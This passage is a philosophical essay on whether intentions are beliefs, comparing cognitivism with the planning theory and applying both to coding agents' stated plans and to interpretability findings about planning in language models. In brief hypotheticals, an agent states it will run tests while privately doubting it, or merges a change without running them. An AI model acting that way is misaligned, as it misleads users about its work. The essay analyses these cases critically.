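Clark also uses an example from Paul, a critic of cognitivism. Anna decides to end an affair and is sure that she will, but her motivation is so weak that she won't try. Clark concludes that she has the belief without the intention. A strong cognitivist could reply that Anna only thinks she believes she will end the affair. But she shows no sign of uncertainty, and Clark compares her to a man who says he wants to be a lawyer but skips his law classes to play the guitar. His behaviour suggests that he doesn't want to be a lawyer, not that he is unsure whether he does. According to Clark, Anna lacks the intention because she was never "going to"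 end the affair, in the sense in which a pan of pasta is going to boil over until someone turns down the heat.

A coding agent could be like Anna if it confidently predicted that it would run the tests while nothing in it was set to run them. On Clark's view, a researcher who found that prediction in the agent's activations would not yet have found an intention.

### Voicing an intention in the words of a prediction

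According to Setiya, the most powerful argument for cognitivism is that people express intentions and predictions in the same words. If assertions express beliefs, and people express intentions by making assertions, then the simplest explanation is that an intention is a belief or at least involves one.

Grice supported the link between intention and belief with an imaginary conversation. A man says he intends to go to a concert on Tuesday. When his friend says he will enjoy it, he replies that he may not be there, because the police want to question him that afternoon and he may be in prison by then. The friend protests that he should have said he intended to go if he wasn't in prison. Marušić and Schwenkler compare "I intend" with "I believe". People who are sure it is raining say "It's raining", whereas "I believe it's raining" suggests some doubt. Likewise, people who have settled on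 going to a party say "I will go", whereas "I intend to go" suggests that they might change their minds or fail.

In *Why Cognitivism?*, Levy questions whether we need to suppose that intentions include beliefs to explain why we express both with "I am going to". An unprepared student may say "I'm going to pass the exam" out of hope, and a five-year-old may say "I am going to be prime minister" out of a wish, but we don't conclude that hopes and wishes include beliefs. Cognitivists can reply that "I am going to" is the standard way to express an intention but an unusual way to express a hope. Levy answers that even the standard use may express the intention without asserting anything, as expressivists about avowals think.

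Davidson had suggested another explanation, which works even if people do express intentions by making assertions. Perhaps saying "I will do it" implies that the speaker believes it, while merely intending to do it doesn't. Levy develops this with Grice's own idea of conversational implicature, something hearers gather from a remark although its content doesn't entail it. Someone who says "Some of the tests passed" suggests that others failed, but can add "in fact, all of them did" without contradicting themselves.

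Levy uses Moore's paradox to decide between entailment and implicature. "It's raining, but I don't believe it's raining" could be true, since it may be raining without my realising it, but asserting or thinking it is equally absurd. "I am going to climb this mountain, but I don't believe I will" also sounds absurd. If that is because intending includes believing, then deciding to climb the mountain without believing one will should be just as absurd, even when unspoken. Levy thinks this is far from clear, since people seem able to resolve to do things they doubt they will manage. Speakers can also withdraw the suggestion of belief, at least when they say "I intend to", since "I intend to climb this mountain, but I suspect I might not make it" sounds fine.

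That last example is weaker than it looks, because Marušić and Schwenkler predict that "I intend to" will sound fine even when the speaker adds a doubt. They also object that, on Davidson's account, it is unclear how anyone could express an intention at all, since whatever people said would express a closely related belief instead.

One answer to this objection is that people express intentions indirectly, by expressing beliefs. Lennertz (2023), in *Uncertainty and Intention*, imagines that your roommate says there are no eggs and you reply, "I will go to the store today." You directly express the belief that you will go, and your roommate infers that you intend to, because the trip is something you would want to make and could choose to make. A habitual sleepwalker could say the same sentence before a nap and express only the belief. You could also add that a friend will drag you there against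 your will, which would cancel the suggestion that you intend to go but not the belief that you will. If so, the same words can convey both because hearers infer intentions from speakers' beliefs about their own conduct, and this doesn't show that every intention comes with a belief.

Lennertz then changes the sentence to "I will probably go to the store today." This expresses high confidence but not belief, yet the speaker still seems to have some sort of intention. For instance, if they need their car to get to the store, it would be irrational to lend it to someone for the whole day. Either they intend to go without believing they will, or they have a partial intention that doesn't commit them to going. Lennertz concludes that intending can't always involve both belief and commitment.

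Brunero, in *Cognitivism about Practical Rationality*, also doubts that people would naturally express every intention by saying "I am going to do A." A golfer facing a difficult putt would more likely say "I'm going to try to make it."

The evidence from language therefore bears more on saying "I will" than on intending. On Davidson's and Lennertz's accounts, a speaker who says "I will run the tests" gives hearers reason to think the speaker expects to run them. An agent that said this while privately putting the chance at one in five would mislead its user, even if it intended to run the tests. "I intend to run the tests" is a weaker assurance, and users should probably treat it as one.

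### Knowing what one is doing without looking

Anscombe and Hampshire thought that anyone who does something intentionally knows that they are doing it. Russell's *Acting as a Reason* gives the example of someone who dials a friend's number by sitting on a phone. They aren't calling the friend intentionally, even once they hear the ringing and realise what is happening. In Anscombe's example, someone opening a window answers the question "What are you doing?" straight away, without first watching their body to see what it is bringing about.

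"Practical knowledge" is philosophers' term for a person's knowledge of what they are intentionally doing. *Intentional Action, Know-how, and Lucky Success* (Kirley 2022) quotes Anscombe as saying that without it, the person isn't carrying out an intention. Anscombe also thought that practical knowledge helps produce the action it is about, whereas an observer's knowledge comes from the action.

Cognitivists have a neat explanation of how I can know what I am doing without observing myself. If intending to open the window includes believing that I am opening it, then I have the belief as soon as I have the intention, without relying on evidence, and in favourable conditions the belief amounts to knowledge. The belief can also help produce the action, because it is part of the intention that produces it. Belief would then be what intentions for the future have in common with intentional action.

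Clark offers a parallel argument about the future. Suppose you are about to open the door, with no idea that there is a cat, when someone asks why you are going to let the cat out. You may well have been going to let it out, but you didn't intend to. This shows that intending takes some awareness of what one is going to do, but not that this awareness has to be a belief that one will succeed, because someone might have the action in mind and still be unsure whether they will succeed.

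Levy's main objection is that knowing what one is doing is much easier than knowing what one will do. Someone can truly say "I'm making bread" while reading a newspaper, because the dough is rising. Someone can be flying to Nepal even if the plane is about to crash. Statements about what is in progress can be true despite pauses, mistakes and eventual failure, so it is fairly safe to believe them without checking. Delay or failure can more easily make a statement about the future false. A coding agent that writes "I am fixing the bug" may be right even if it never finishes, but "I will have fixed it by noon" is false if the agent is still working at one o'clock. Before noon, it might also lose track of the task or drop it for something else.

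Cognitivists could limit their claim to actions already in progress, but then belief would no longer be what the different kinds of intention have in common. The claim would also no longer be relevant to stated plans, which are about the future.

Grice and Paul favour a rival explanation of practical knowledge. I know what I intend and roughly what I am able to do, and from these I infer what I am doing or will do. Other people can't make the inference in the same way, because they lack my access to my intentions. As Russell points out, this makes practical knowledge less mysterious but gives up much of what Anscombe claimed. On this account, the knowledge rests on evidence, doesn't always accompany intentional action, and doesn't help produce the action.

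Marušić and Schwenkler reply by pointing to how people answer questions about their own future. When a friend asks Daniel whether he will be at a wedding, he considers whether he would enjoy it, what it would cost and whether he ought to go, rather than reviewing his record of attending weddings. Once he has decided, he has his answer. They think the best explanation is that his decision is a belief about what he will do, so he doesn't have to infer the belief from the decision. But Daniel might answer, "I've decided to go, but I never get round to booking these things." People do take their records into account when those records are bad, which suggests that they may be inferring what they will do from what they have decided, and that reliable people hardly notice making the inference.

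### Deriving the norms on intention from the norms on belief

It is irrational to intend to fly to New York this afternoon and also intend to fly to San Francisco then, knowing that one can't do both, but it isn't irrational to want to do both. Cognitivists can explain the difference because, on their view, someone with both intentions believes that they will be on each flight and that they can't be on both, and these beliefs are inconsistent.

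Cognitivists have tried to explain in a similar way why people who intend an end must also intend the means they think necessary. Suppose a traveller intends to go to New York and thinks she will get there only if she intends to buy a ticket, but doesn't intend to buy one. The following derivation is adapted from Brunero, who follows Setiya.

1. The traveller intends to go to New York, so she believes that she will go.
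2. She believes that she will go only if she intends to buy a ticket.
3. Rationality requires anyone who believes P, and believes that if P then Q, either to believe Q or to give up one of the other two beliefs.
4. So she must stop believing that she will go, stop believing that going depends on intending to buy a ticket, or come to believe that she intends to buy one.
5. If she stops believing that she will go, she no longer intends to go. If she stops believing that going depends on intending to buy a ticket, she no longer regards that intention as necessary. Either change makes her coherent again.
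6. If she comes to believe that she intends to buy a ticket, then she does intend to buy one, and this too makes her coherent.

Bratman and Brunero reject the last step. People can be wrong about their own intentions, so the traveller could satisfy every norm on belief by wrongly thinking that she intends to buy a ticket, and still lack the intention she needs. Setiya tried to avoid this problem by arguing that a false belief about one's intentions would itself be irrational in this situation. Brunero answers that such a mistake needn't involve any incoherence among her attitudes. An AI system could have the same problem if it described itself as intending to reserve a test server when it had no such intention.

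Brunero also attacks the first step. A man wants to move a heavy log that has fallen on his porch, but has no idea whether he will manage it. He seems to intend to lift the log without believing that he will. Harman says of such cases that the man only intends to *try* to lift it. But suppose the man thinks he can't lift the log unless he bends his knees, and yet doesn't intend to bend them. He is being irrational. If he only intends to try, however, the cognitivist can't call him irrational, because he can try with straight legs. Harman's reply therefore preserves the link between intention and belief, but leaves cognitivists unable to explain the norm.

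Cognitivists might do better with a weaker link between intention and belief. Wallace proposed that intending to do something involves only believing that it is possible. Brunero prefers the even weaker claim that nobody intends to do what they believe they certainly won't do. Suppose the traveller notices that she doesn't intend to buy a ticket, and believes that without that intention she certainly won't go. The norms on belief then require her either to revise one of these beliefs or to conclude that she certainly won't go, in which case she no longer intends to go. Brunero thinks this is the best derivation cognitivists have.

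He still rejects it, because it gives the wrong advice. When beliefs conflict, we should keep the ones with the best evidence. The traveller has excellent evidence that she doesn't intend to buy a ticket, since she can tell by reflecting for a moment. So under the norms on belief, she should nearly always conclude that she isn't going to New York. But she can rationally buy the ticket instead, and often that is the obvious thing to do.

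This seems to me the most damaging objection to the argument from norms. Marušić and Schwenkler could answer that the traveller's belief that she will go rests on practical reasoning, so evidence that she has done nothing about it needn't make her give it up. But then whether she should keep her goal depends on practical reasoning, and the norm no longer comes from the ordinary norms on belief. Ratoff can't give this answer, because Ratoff allows only evidence. The reply would have to be that the traveller's evidence that she will go, such as a long record of similar trips, can outweigh her evidence that she has no plan to buy a ticket. Sometimes it will, but a first-time traveller, who has no such record, can also rationally decide to buy a ticket.

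Velleman asked why people's intentions should have to be consistent if they had no view about whether they would carry them out. Brunero replies with a farmer who grows five kinds of fruit and each day brings four of them, chosen at random, to market. A shopper who knows this can consistently believe of each fruit that she will probably buy it, since the chance that it will be there is four in five. But it is irrational for her to intend to buy all five, because she knows that only four will be there. So intentions have to be consistent even when the beliefs that go with them are only about what is probable. Brunero doesn't say where the requirement comes from in that case, and critics of cognitivism still have to explain it.

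Velleman also asked why other people should plan on his being in Chicago on Tuesday if he had no view on whether he would be. Levy replies that they rely on his having told them he will be there. People also often make plans without assuming success. A basketball player who sees a teammate about to shoot moves into position for the rebound, which would be pointless if the shot were certain to go in. Similarly, a team can plan around a coding agent's intention to finish by noon while keeping someone free in case it doesn't.

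### Licensed wishful thinking

If deciding to do something includes coming to believe that one will do it, then people form beliefs because they want them to be true. Grice said that this would make every decision "a case of licensed wishful thinking". Before I decide to go for a walk, I usually have too little evidence that I will go. I decide to go because a walk seems attractive, which is no evidence that I will take one. Forming beliefs this way is irrational in other matters, but deciding to go for a walk is rational. Grice concluded that the state of will on which we base our expectations can't itself include a belief.

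Velleman and Harman replied that forming the belief produces the evidence for it. Once I have decided to go for a walk, I know that I have decided and that I tend to do what I decide. I had too little evidence before I formed the belief that I would go, but I knew that I would have enough afterwards.

Langton objected that this turns deciding into a leap of faith. Holton illustrates the difficulty with a box containing a card that is whatever colour you believe it to be. If you believe that the card is red, you will be right. But it is unclear whether you can simply start believing that it is red, and even if you can, this seems the wrong way to form a belief, since beliefs are supposed to fit the facts. The example is a serious problem for Velleman's reply, because the card meets the condition he relies on and we still hesitate to call the belief reasonable.

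Setiya replied that we are entitled to form these beliefs without prior evidence when we know how to do the thing. I know how to walk, so I may believe that I will go for a walk just by deciding to. I don't know how to make the card red, since I have no way of changing its colour except by having the belief.

Russell raises two problems for this reply. First, it can be rational to decide to dance the tango at one's wedding before one knows how, and people often take lessons because they have made such a decision. Second, know-how doesn't favor one option over another. Someone may know how to walk and how to cycle, and decide to walk because they prefer it. Their know-how supports the belief that they will cycle just as much as the belief that they will walk, so they still believe they will walk because they want to, not because they know how.

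Marušić and Schwenkler argue that when it is up to me whether I go for a walk, I don't need evidence to believe that I will, because the answer depends on what I decide and there is no independent fact for evidence to settle. They distinguish beliefs that aim to reflect the truth from beliefs that aim to create it, and hold that Grice's complaint applies only to the first kind. My reasons for the belief still have to show that the walk is worth taking, not just that it would be pleasant to believe I will take it. Evidence that the action will be hard may lead me to look for ways around the difficulty, but evidence that it is impossible should make me weaken or give up the belief.

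But very little is entirely up to anyone. Whether I take a walk tomorrow depends partly on whether I remember, and my record of forgetting is evidence about whether I will. Marušić and Schwenkler accept this and say that such intentions are conditional. I intend, and believe, that I will take a walk if nothing prevents me and I don't forget. This protects the view but makes the belief less informative to other people. If a coding agent believes only that it will run the tests if nothing goes wrong, a user still needs to know how often things go wrong.

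The Stanford entry describes reliabilist views on which someone can know that they will do something by intending to do it, as long as their intentions of that kind reliably lead to action. They need no evidence beforehand, just as people don't usually check their eyesight before believing what they see. This fits the sensible practice of trusting the plans of people who carry them out. It also means that a forgetful person and a reliable one can make the same decision in the same frame of mind, but only the reliable one will know what they are going to do. Grice could still ask what entitles the reliable person to this belief if they have never noticed that they are reliable.

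Ratoff doesn't face the charge of wishful thinking, because on the radical view people form their intentions from evidence about what they will do. The problem is that people often have to choose when the evidence favours neither option. Suppose that two test servers are equally good and that an engineer is equally likely to use either one. If intending to use the first server is predicting that she will, she has no grounds for the intention and should suspend judgement, but it is rational for her to just pick a server. Ratoff suggests that the evidence never balances exactly, but the engineer doesn't need to find the difference before she picks.

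## Cases where intention and belief come apart

One clear case of someone intending to do something without believing they will do it would refute cognitivism, because cognitivism is a claim about every intention. Critics have offered several such cases, and some cognitivists have changed their view in response.

### Intending without believing

Davidson describes a man who presses hard as he writes because he wants to make ten carbon copies. He doesn't know whether the pressure is reaching the bottom sheet. If all ten copies come out legible, he has made them intentionally, even though "all he knows is that he is trying" (Davidson, quoted in the Stanford entry on intention).

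That action is already under way, whereas a stated plan is about the future. Alonso (2020), in *The Limits of Partial Doxasticism*, extends the example to cover future action. Before he starts writing, the man can intend to make ten copies later while doubting that he will succeed. Alonso also discusses Bratman's example of someone who intends to carry out a rescue and knows it will be difficult. She is fully committed to it but believes neither that she will succeed nor that she will fail.

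People sometimes doubt that they will do what they intend, even when the task is easy. Schwenkler's *Intention as Belief* cites Bratman's case of a person who intends to stop at a bookshop on the way home but doesn't believe that they will. In the Stanford entry's version, a man intends to post some bills on his way to work but doesn't believe he will, because he knows he is forgetful and doubts that he will think of them as he passes the postbox.

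Setiya, who is a cognitivist, added the case of a patient recovering from paralysis. The patient isn't sure whether he can clench his fist yet, and he tries to do it behind his back, under anaesthetic, so he can't see or feel the result. His hand closes, and he seems to have clenched it intentionally, as he intended, without believing that he was doing so.

### How cognitivists reply

Harman and Velleman reply that people in these cases only intend to *try*, which is also what Harman says about the man with the fallen log. The man with the carbon paper believes that he will try to make ten copies, so his belief matches his intention. But a person fulfils an intention to try just by trying. If seven of the sheets come out blank, the man has still done everything he intended, so it is hard to see why he should feel that his plan failed. The reply works even less well for the forgetful man.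 He won't try to post the bills if he forgets them, so he doesn't believe that he will try.

Another reply is that belief comes in degrees. Pears held that anyone who intends to do something gives it at least some probability, and Setiya holds that forming an intention makes people more confident that they will act. Before deciding to post the bills, the forgetful man might have thought it 5% likely that he would, and afterwards 40% likely. This fits all the examples, but cognitivists then have to say how much confidence an intention requires. If they require more than 50%, they exclude a rescuer who puts her chances at 40%. Pears required only that it be above zero, because he thought people could intend to climb Mount Everest. But as Alonso points out, someone who is 30% confident of success should be 70% confident of failure, which may be enough to count as believing that they will fail.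 Alonso also considers a threshold of about 33%, because philosophers often treat confidence between 33% and 66% as suspending judgement.

Wherever they set the threshold, cognitivists who give this reply lose one of their best explanations, which is that people can build further plans on an intention because it includes the belief that they will carry it out. Alonso imagines someone who intends to visit New York next weekend but is only 40% confident of being there. She could arrange dinner with an old friend in New York or plan to mend her garage door at home. Judging by her confidence alone, she should plan the repair. But suppose the dinner is worth 10 to her and the repair 4, and a plan is worth nothing if she is in the wrong city. Planning the dinner then has an expected value of 0.4 × 10 = 4, and planning the repair has an expected value of 0.6 × 4 = 2.4. She should arrange the dinner,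 but only because she values it so highly, and how much she values it is not part of her partial belief. Alonso concludes that the partial-belief view is quite different from cognitivism, rather than a minor variation on it.

A third reply is that people can be doing something they never finish. The man with the carbon paper may know that he is making ten copies, even if he will have to go over some of them again. Thompson extends this to the future by treating someone who intends to do something as already on the way to doing it. People do say "Kieran is visiting the zoo next Thursday" before Kieran has taken any steps towards going. But someone can intend to blink at three o'clock tomorrow, which needs no preparation, and it is unclear what it would mean to be on the way to that blink. The reply would also make stated plans uninformative, because if "I will post the bills" means only that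 the man is in some faint sense on the way to posting them, it could be true even if they stay in his bag for a month.

Lennertz says that Marušić and Schwenkler allow for "weak" intentions, which people expect they may abandon if things get difficult or tempting. He replies that nearly all intentions are weak in this sense, since most people would drop their plans for a billion dollars. Weak intentions also don't cover the forgetful man, who expects to forget his plan rather than abandon it. His case is probably the hardest for cognitivists to explain away.

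### Believing without intending

Cases of belief without intention are easier to find. Suppose a man whose job is to pump water into a house discovers that the water is poisoned, and keeps pumping because he wants his pay. He believes he will poison the people inside, but he doesn't intend to, because none of his plans would fail if the poison turned out to be harmless.

Strong cognitivists have to keep beliefs such as the expectation that one will trip over a step from counting as intentions. Bratman objected that Velleman's early theory couldn't do this, and he called it the problem of promiscuity. Velleman later replaced the theory's desire to know what one is doing with an aim that operates below the level of the person's own wishes, but according to the Stanford entry, the same problem threatens this version. Someone who expects to mispronounce the word "anemone" will usually take extra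 care with it, which is the opposite of what the theory predicts.

Marušić and Schwenkler can exclude the case of the mispronounced word, because they count a belief as an intention only if it rests on seeing the action as worthwhile. The man at the pump is slightly harder to exclude, since his belief about the poisoning depends on his decision to keep pumping. They could answer that he sees a point only in the pumping and merely infers that the poisoning will follow.

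### Different reasons and different mistakes

Davidson thought the strongest argument against identifying intention with belief was that reasons for intending to do something differ from reasons for believing one will do it. His example is a sailor who sees a squall coming. Capsizing would be bad, and taking in some of the mainsail will prevent it. These are good reasons for the sailor to intend to take in sail, but they aren't in themselves evidence that he will. To predict that, an onlooker would also need to know that he has noticed the squall and doesn't want to capsize.

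Velleman answered that reasoning about what to do is a kind of reasoning about what is true. Marušić and Schwenkler accept that reasons for acting differ from reasons for thinking something true, but say that a belief can rest on either kind. Their reply answers Davidson only if a belief can properly rest on considerations that don't make it more likely to be true. Grice denied that it can, objecting that this would license wishful thinking.

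Anscombe pointed out that intentions and beliefs also go wrong in different ways. If a shopper has butter on his list but buys margarine, he has made a mistake in performance, not in judgement. Similarly, if a coding agent intends to run the tests but merges its change without running them, although nothing prevented it, its mistake is in what it did. Anscombe made an exception for failures that result from a false belief about how to do the thing. If the agent ran a script called "test" without realising that it only checked the formatting, its mistake was in what it believed about the script.

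Cognitivists can agree with all of this and add that the shopper also had a false belief about what he would buy. But people normally correct a false belief by changing their minds, whereas the shopper should change what is in his bag. So cognitivists need a kind of belief that people can reasonably keep when it doesn't match the facts, as long as there is still time to change the facts.

### Intentions as parts of plans

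If an intention isn't a belief, we need another account of what it adds to a desire. Bratman (1984), in *Two Faces of Intention*, starts from the fact that people decide in advance what to do. They have limited time and attention, so they can't keep working out what would be best. Instead, they form partial plans and fill in the details later. Bratman's planning theory treats intentions as the elements of these plans, and as a distinct state of mind that can't be reduced to desires and beliefs.

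An intention can settle a question even when neither option is better. Suppose a woman on a work trip decides to fly home to San Francisco on Sunday evening, though she might have liked a Monday flight equally well. Before she decided, her wish to get home was one consideration among others. Now she has stopped weighing the two flights, and she will go to the airport on Sunday evening unless something changes.

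Her intention also gives her new problems to solve, such as how to get to the airport, so she starts to think about taxis and trains. Bratman uses "means-end coherence" for the requirement to intend the means one thinks necessary for one's ends. Cognitivists tried to derive this requirement from the norms on belief.

The intention also rules options out. If a friend invites her to dinner on Sunday evening, she doesn't have to compare the dinner with the flight, because the dinner conflicts with what she has already decided. Bratman calls a person's intentions weakly consistent if they fit into a single plan that could be carried out, and strongly consistent if that plan could be carried out in a world where the person's beliefs are true. Desires don't have to meet either standard.

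Finally, intentions resist reconsideration. If the woman reconsidered every hour, she and the person meeting her would both lose the benefit of her decision. She should think again if the airline cancels the flight, but not just because she feels a little lazy on Sunday afternoon. Holton calls some intentions resolutions. According to a review of his book *Willing, Wanting, Waiting* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, a resolution comes with a second intention not to abandon the first when the expected temptation arrives.

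None of this requires her to believe that she will be on the plane. Strong consistency rules out intending to fly while believing that she won't, but she can intend to fly without having a settled view about whether she will. This is why the planning theory can account for the rescuer and the forgetful man.

Bratman originally defended these requirements on the practical ground that people who meet them get more of what they want in the long run. He didn't think that an intention gives someone an extra reason to act. If it did, a foolish decision could become sensible just because someone had made it. But the habit of meeting the requirements can be useful in general and still give bad results in a particular case. If its general usefulness is a reason to follow it in that case, then intentions do seem to provide reasons. If not, Bratman seems to be recommending a habit that is useful overall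 but sometimes irrational to follow. He later argued that consistent and coherent plans also help people govern their own lives. Bratman (2016) still treats it as an open question why these are requirements of rationality, since inconsistent intentions can sometimes seem the better way to get what one wants.

Bratman says that people who build one plan on another usually believe they will carry out the earlier intention, but that this belief isn't part of the intention. Cognitivists object that the belief might then be missing just when someone needs it. Alonso suggests that people can rely on succeeding without believing that they will, as the woman who books a dinner in New York might.

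### Aiming at two goals that exclude each other

Bratman's most discussed example involves two video games. An ambidextrous player plays both at the same time, trying to hit a difficult target in each. The games are linked so that both shut down if he is about to hit both targets at once. He therefore knows that he can't hit both, but he gets a reward for hitting either one.

It can be reasonable for him to aim at both targets. Suppose he has an independent 40% chance of hitting each one, and playing both games doesn't make him worse at either. If he aims at one target, he has a 40% chance of the reward. If he aims at both, his chance of hitting exactly one is 2 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 48%, so he does better even if every double hit would shut down the machines.

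Suppose the player hits the first target through skill, in the way he was trying to. He has hit it intentionally. If that means he intended to hit it, he must also have intended to hit the second, because he had the same attitude to both. But he knew he couldn't hit both, so it would have been irrational to intend to hit each of them, and he wasn't being irrational. Bratman concludes that people can do something intentionally without having intended to do it. The player intended to try for each target, and he could carry out both intentions.

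McCann thought the drawbacks of this view were too great. We would naturally say that the player shot at the first target with the intention of hitting it. Bratman has to call the phrase "with the intention of" ambiguous and introduce a further state, a "guiding desire," to explain how the player aims at something he doesn't intend. An alternative is to say that the player did intend to hit each target, and that the consistency requirement is sensible but has exceptions.

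Holton's solution is that the player has two partial intentions. In a similar example, someone with overdue library books plans both to return them and to renew them, in case one plan fails, and so has to pack both the books and his laptop. According to Lennertz, Holton thinks that partial intentions still limit deliberation and help people to coordinate, much as ordinary intentions do. They are partial because the person has another plan for reaching the same goal. This account fits the library example well, but not someone who says "I will probably go to the store" and has no other plan for getting eggs. It is also unclear whether intentions come in fine degrees, as confidence does. If someone says "It is improbable that I will go to the store" and then goes, we wouldn't say that they had carried out a slight intention to go.

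A broader objection is that the planning theory doesn't explain why we use one word for intending to do something later, acting with an intention, and acting intentionally. Someone can intentionally catch a ball that a friend throws without warning, and this doesn't seem to involve a plan. Velleman asked why intentional action must involve intention if intentions are plans. Bratman could answer that it needn't, but then the theory no longer unifies the three uses. Cognitivists do better because they can say that all three involve a belief about what one is doing or will do. This isn't a serious defect for judging stated plans, though, because stated plans are about the future, and the planning theory is best at explaining intentions for the future.

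### Saying "I will do A" with 40% confidence

Suppose an engineer tells a colleague, "I will fix this bug today." She has cleared her afternoon for it, but privately she puts her chance of success at 40%. By the usual thresholds for belief, she believes neither that she will fix it nor that she won't. The theories differ on how to assess her statement.

| Theory | Is she sincere? | Does the statement express a belief? | What would show it false? |
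| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Strong cognitivism | No. She lacks the belief, so she lacks the intention | Yes, the belief that is at least part of the intention | The bug is still there at midnight. Any intention to fix it would then have been, or included, a false belief |
| Weak cognitivism | No. She can't have the intention without the belief | Yes, the belief that accompanies the intention | The bug is still there at midnight. An intention to fix it would have failed without being false |
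| Planning theory | Yes, if she is committed to fixing it | Not just by voicing an intention, though the words "I will" may convey one | As a forecast, the bug still being there at midnight. As a bare expression of intention, nothing |

Clark, a weak cognitivist, holds that to believe something is to represent it as true in such a way that one is in error if it isn't. By this test, the engineer doesn't believe she will fix the bug, because she thought failure more likely than not and so won't have been in error if she fails. A cognitivist should therefore say that she only intends to try, and that she should have said she would try. A cognitivist who accepts partial belief can call her sincere if the threshold for confidence is zero or 33%, but not if it is 50%.

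Marušić and Schwenkler could also question the figure of 40%. They think that when an action is up to us, it is a form of what Sartre called bad faith to settle whether we believe we will do it just by weighing the evidence. So if the engineer doubts whether she will bother, she should make up her mind instead of estimating. But if she doubts whether anyone could find the fault in one afternoon, finding it isn't simply up to her, and her colleague needs an estimate.

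On the planning theory, the engineer is sincere about what she intends but may still mislead her colleague about what she expects. Lennertz holds that "I will" directly expresses belief, which would explain why "I will fix it today, but I'm not sure I will" sounds wrong. "I will probably fix it today, but I might not" sounds fine, but she can't honestly say that either, because she gives herself only a 40% chance. Lennertz also quotes Mele's observation that English speakers are reluctant to say that someone intends to do something if that person thinks the chance of doing it is below 50%. Mele takes this as a sign that the ordinary concept of intention includes some condition about confidence, perhaps only a negative one. Ordinary usage therefore counts somewhat against the planning theory's verdict, but it doesn't show that the engineer must believe she will succeed. She could avoid the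 problem by saying, "I'm going to work on it all afternoon, but it may well not be fixed today."

The planning theory also suggests that her sincerity would be in doubt if she never looked for the cause of the bug, accepted another job that would fill the afternoon, or dropped the task although nothing had changed. Failing to fix the bug would be much weaker evidence of insincerity. If she made ten such statements and her 40% estimates were accurate, she would fix about four of the bugs. On either standard form of cognitivism, all ten statements would be insincere, even the ones that came true, whereas on the planning theory all ten could be sincere expressions of intention.

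## Judging whether an AI system has intentions its statements could express

The planning theory and cognitivism differ on whether the engineer with a 40% chance of fixing her bug is sincere, but both assume that she has beliefs and plans. People dispute whether a coding agent has either. If nothing about the agent amounts to an intention, then its statement "I will run the tests before I merge the change" is neither sincere nor a lie.

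### Three kinds of test

Philosophers disagree about what it takes to have a belief or an intention, so they look for different evidence. Representationalists look inside the system for a state that represents something and plays the right part in producing behaviour. *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* describes one way to do this. Researchers make separate lists of the functions that common sense gives to beliefs, desires and intentions, then look for an internal state that performs the functions on only one list. If that is the list for intentions, they conclude that the state is an intention. The paper argues that such findings also need support from behaviour.

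A dispositional test checks what the system would do in a range of circumstances. An agent with a robust disposition to run software tests would restart the test server if it were down, and would still run the tests if the user had worded the request differently.

Interpretationists hold that a system has certain beliefs and goals if we can predict its behaviour well enough by supposing that it is rational and has them. On this view, it doesn't matter what the system is like inside. This test may seem too easy to pass, since we can predict a thermostat by supposing that it wants the room to be at 20 degrees. Interpretationists answer that beliefs and goals have to be the best explanation of fairly complex behaviour, and the thermostat's wiring explains what it does just as well.

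These tests can disagree. A machine that looked up every reply in an impossibly large table might behave just like a person with beliefs and goals, but it would have none of the states representationalists look for. Some researchers therefore combine tests. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had an agent navigate a grid towards a goal. They compared its moves with the best possible ones on grids of different sizes and examined its internal representations. They point out that there is no established method for attributing goals to such agents.

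### What models represent

Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, argue that language models meet five conditions that philosophers have proposed for representing the world. One is that a system's internal states carry information about the world. In their main example, researchers trained a small model on lists of moves from the board game Othello, such as "F5 D6 C3", without describing the rules or the board. The researchers could then use probes to determine from the model's activations whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7%.

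These states must also affect what the system does. The philosopher Iwan Williams gives an example in the AITEC Philosophy Podcast episode *Iwan Williams*. True and false statements tend to produce different patterns of activations in a model. Researchers can make the model answer as if Paris were not the capital of France by pushing its activations towards the pattern for false statements.

The other three conditions concern reasoning, structure and origin. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that models reason effectively with their representations, that the relations between their representations of colours and directions mirror those between the real ones, and that training selects for representations much as evolution does. The Othello results count against the common objection that models have only memorised their training text. Every game of Othello begins with one of four moves, and when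 the researchers left all the games that began with one of them out of the training data, the model played those games just as well as the others.

This is good evidence that language models represent things, but the Othello model shows why that isn't enough for intention. It kept track of the pieces and produced legal moves, which it could do without trying to win. Goldstein and Levinstein accept that beliefs, desires and intentions also require robust dispositions to act, and they leave open whether language models have these. That depends on whether a model's outputs are stable enough for goals to be the best explanation of them. They find models' behaviour in games suggestive but not decisive.

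### States that direct behaviour

An intention has to do more than influence behaviour. Ward (2026), in *Directive representation and the Job Description Challenge*, distinguishes descriptive states, which carry information about the world, from directive states, which shape what a system does. Some directive states only trigger behaviour. For example, the firing of a nerve cell in the spinal cord makes a muscle contract but doesn't represent a command to contract. Ward argues that a directive state is a representation only if it can help bring about an outcome through different behaviours in different conditions.

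If a state inside a coding agent only ever caused it to type one particular test command, that state would be a trigger. A state that instead led the agent to restart the server, install a missing package or find another command, depending on the problem, would be a much better candidate for representing the goal of testing the change. Ward thinks that under this standard we would say far less often that directive states represent anything.

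Williams's *Intention-like representations in language models?* looks for states of this kind. It lists five features of human intentions: they direct behaviour, can concern the near or distant future, can be specific or abstract, involve commitment, and play a part in planning. Williams then checks two kinds of state that researchers have found in language models against this list.

The first comes from work by Todd and colleagues on how models continue patterns. Given "rich, poor, young, old, big, small, up", a model will continue with "down". The researchers extracted a pattern of activations, called a function vector, that plays an important part in this. When they inserted it into a model processing just the word "common", the model produced "rare". The vector is quite abstract, because it leads to a different word for each input. The researchers also found vectors for translating English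 into Spanish and for naming countries' capitals.

The second comes from Anthropic's research on how Claude writes rhymes. Given a first line about someone who saw a carrot and had to grab it, Claude wrote a second line ending in "a starving rabbit". A feature for "rabbit" was active before Claude began the second line, and it influenced both the last word and the words leading up to it. This resembles planning, since Claude seems to have chosen the other words to suit the ending. Maar et al. (2026, *What's the Plan?*) later altered several models' activations at the end of the previous line, which changed both the rhyme and the words before it. They found such planning in models with as few as one billion parameters, which is small by current standards, so planning a few words ahead is probably not a sign of much sophistication.

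Williams's verdict is mixed. Both kinds of state direct what the model writes, but a function vector can also be active while the model is still reading a prompt, when there is no output to direct. It is also unclear whether these states are *for* directing output in the way that a heart is for pumping blood. The first stage of training adjusts a model to predict text that people have already written, so the states' ability to direct the model's own writing may be a side effect.

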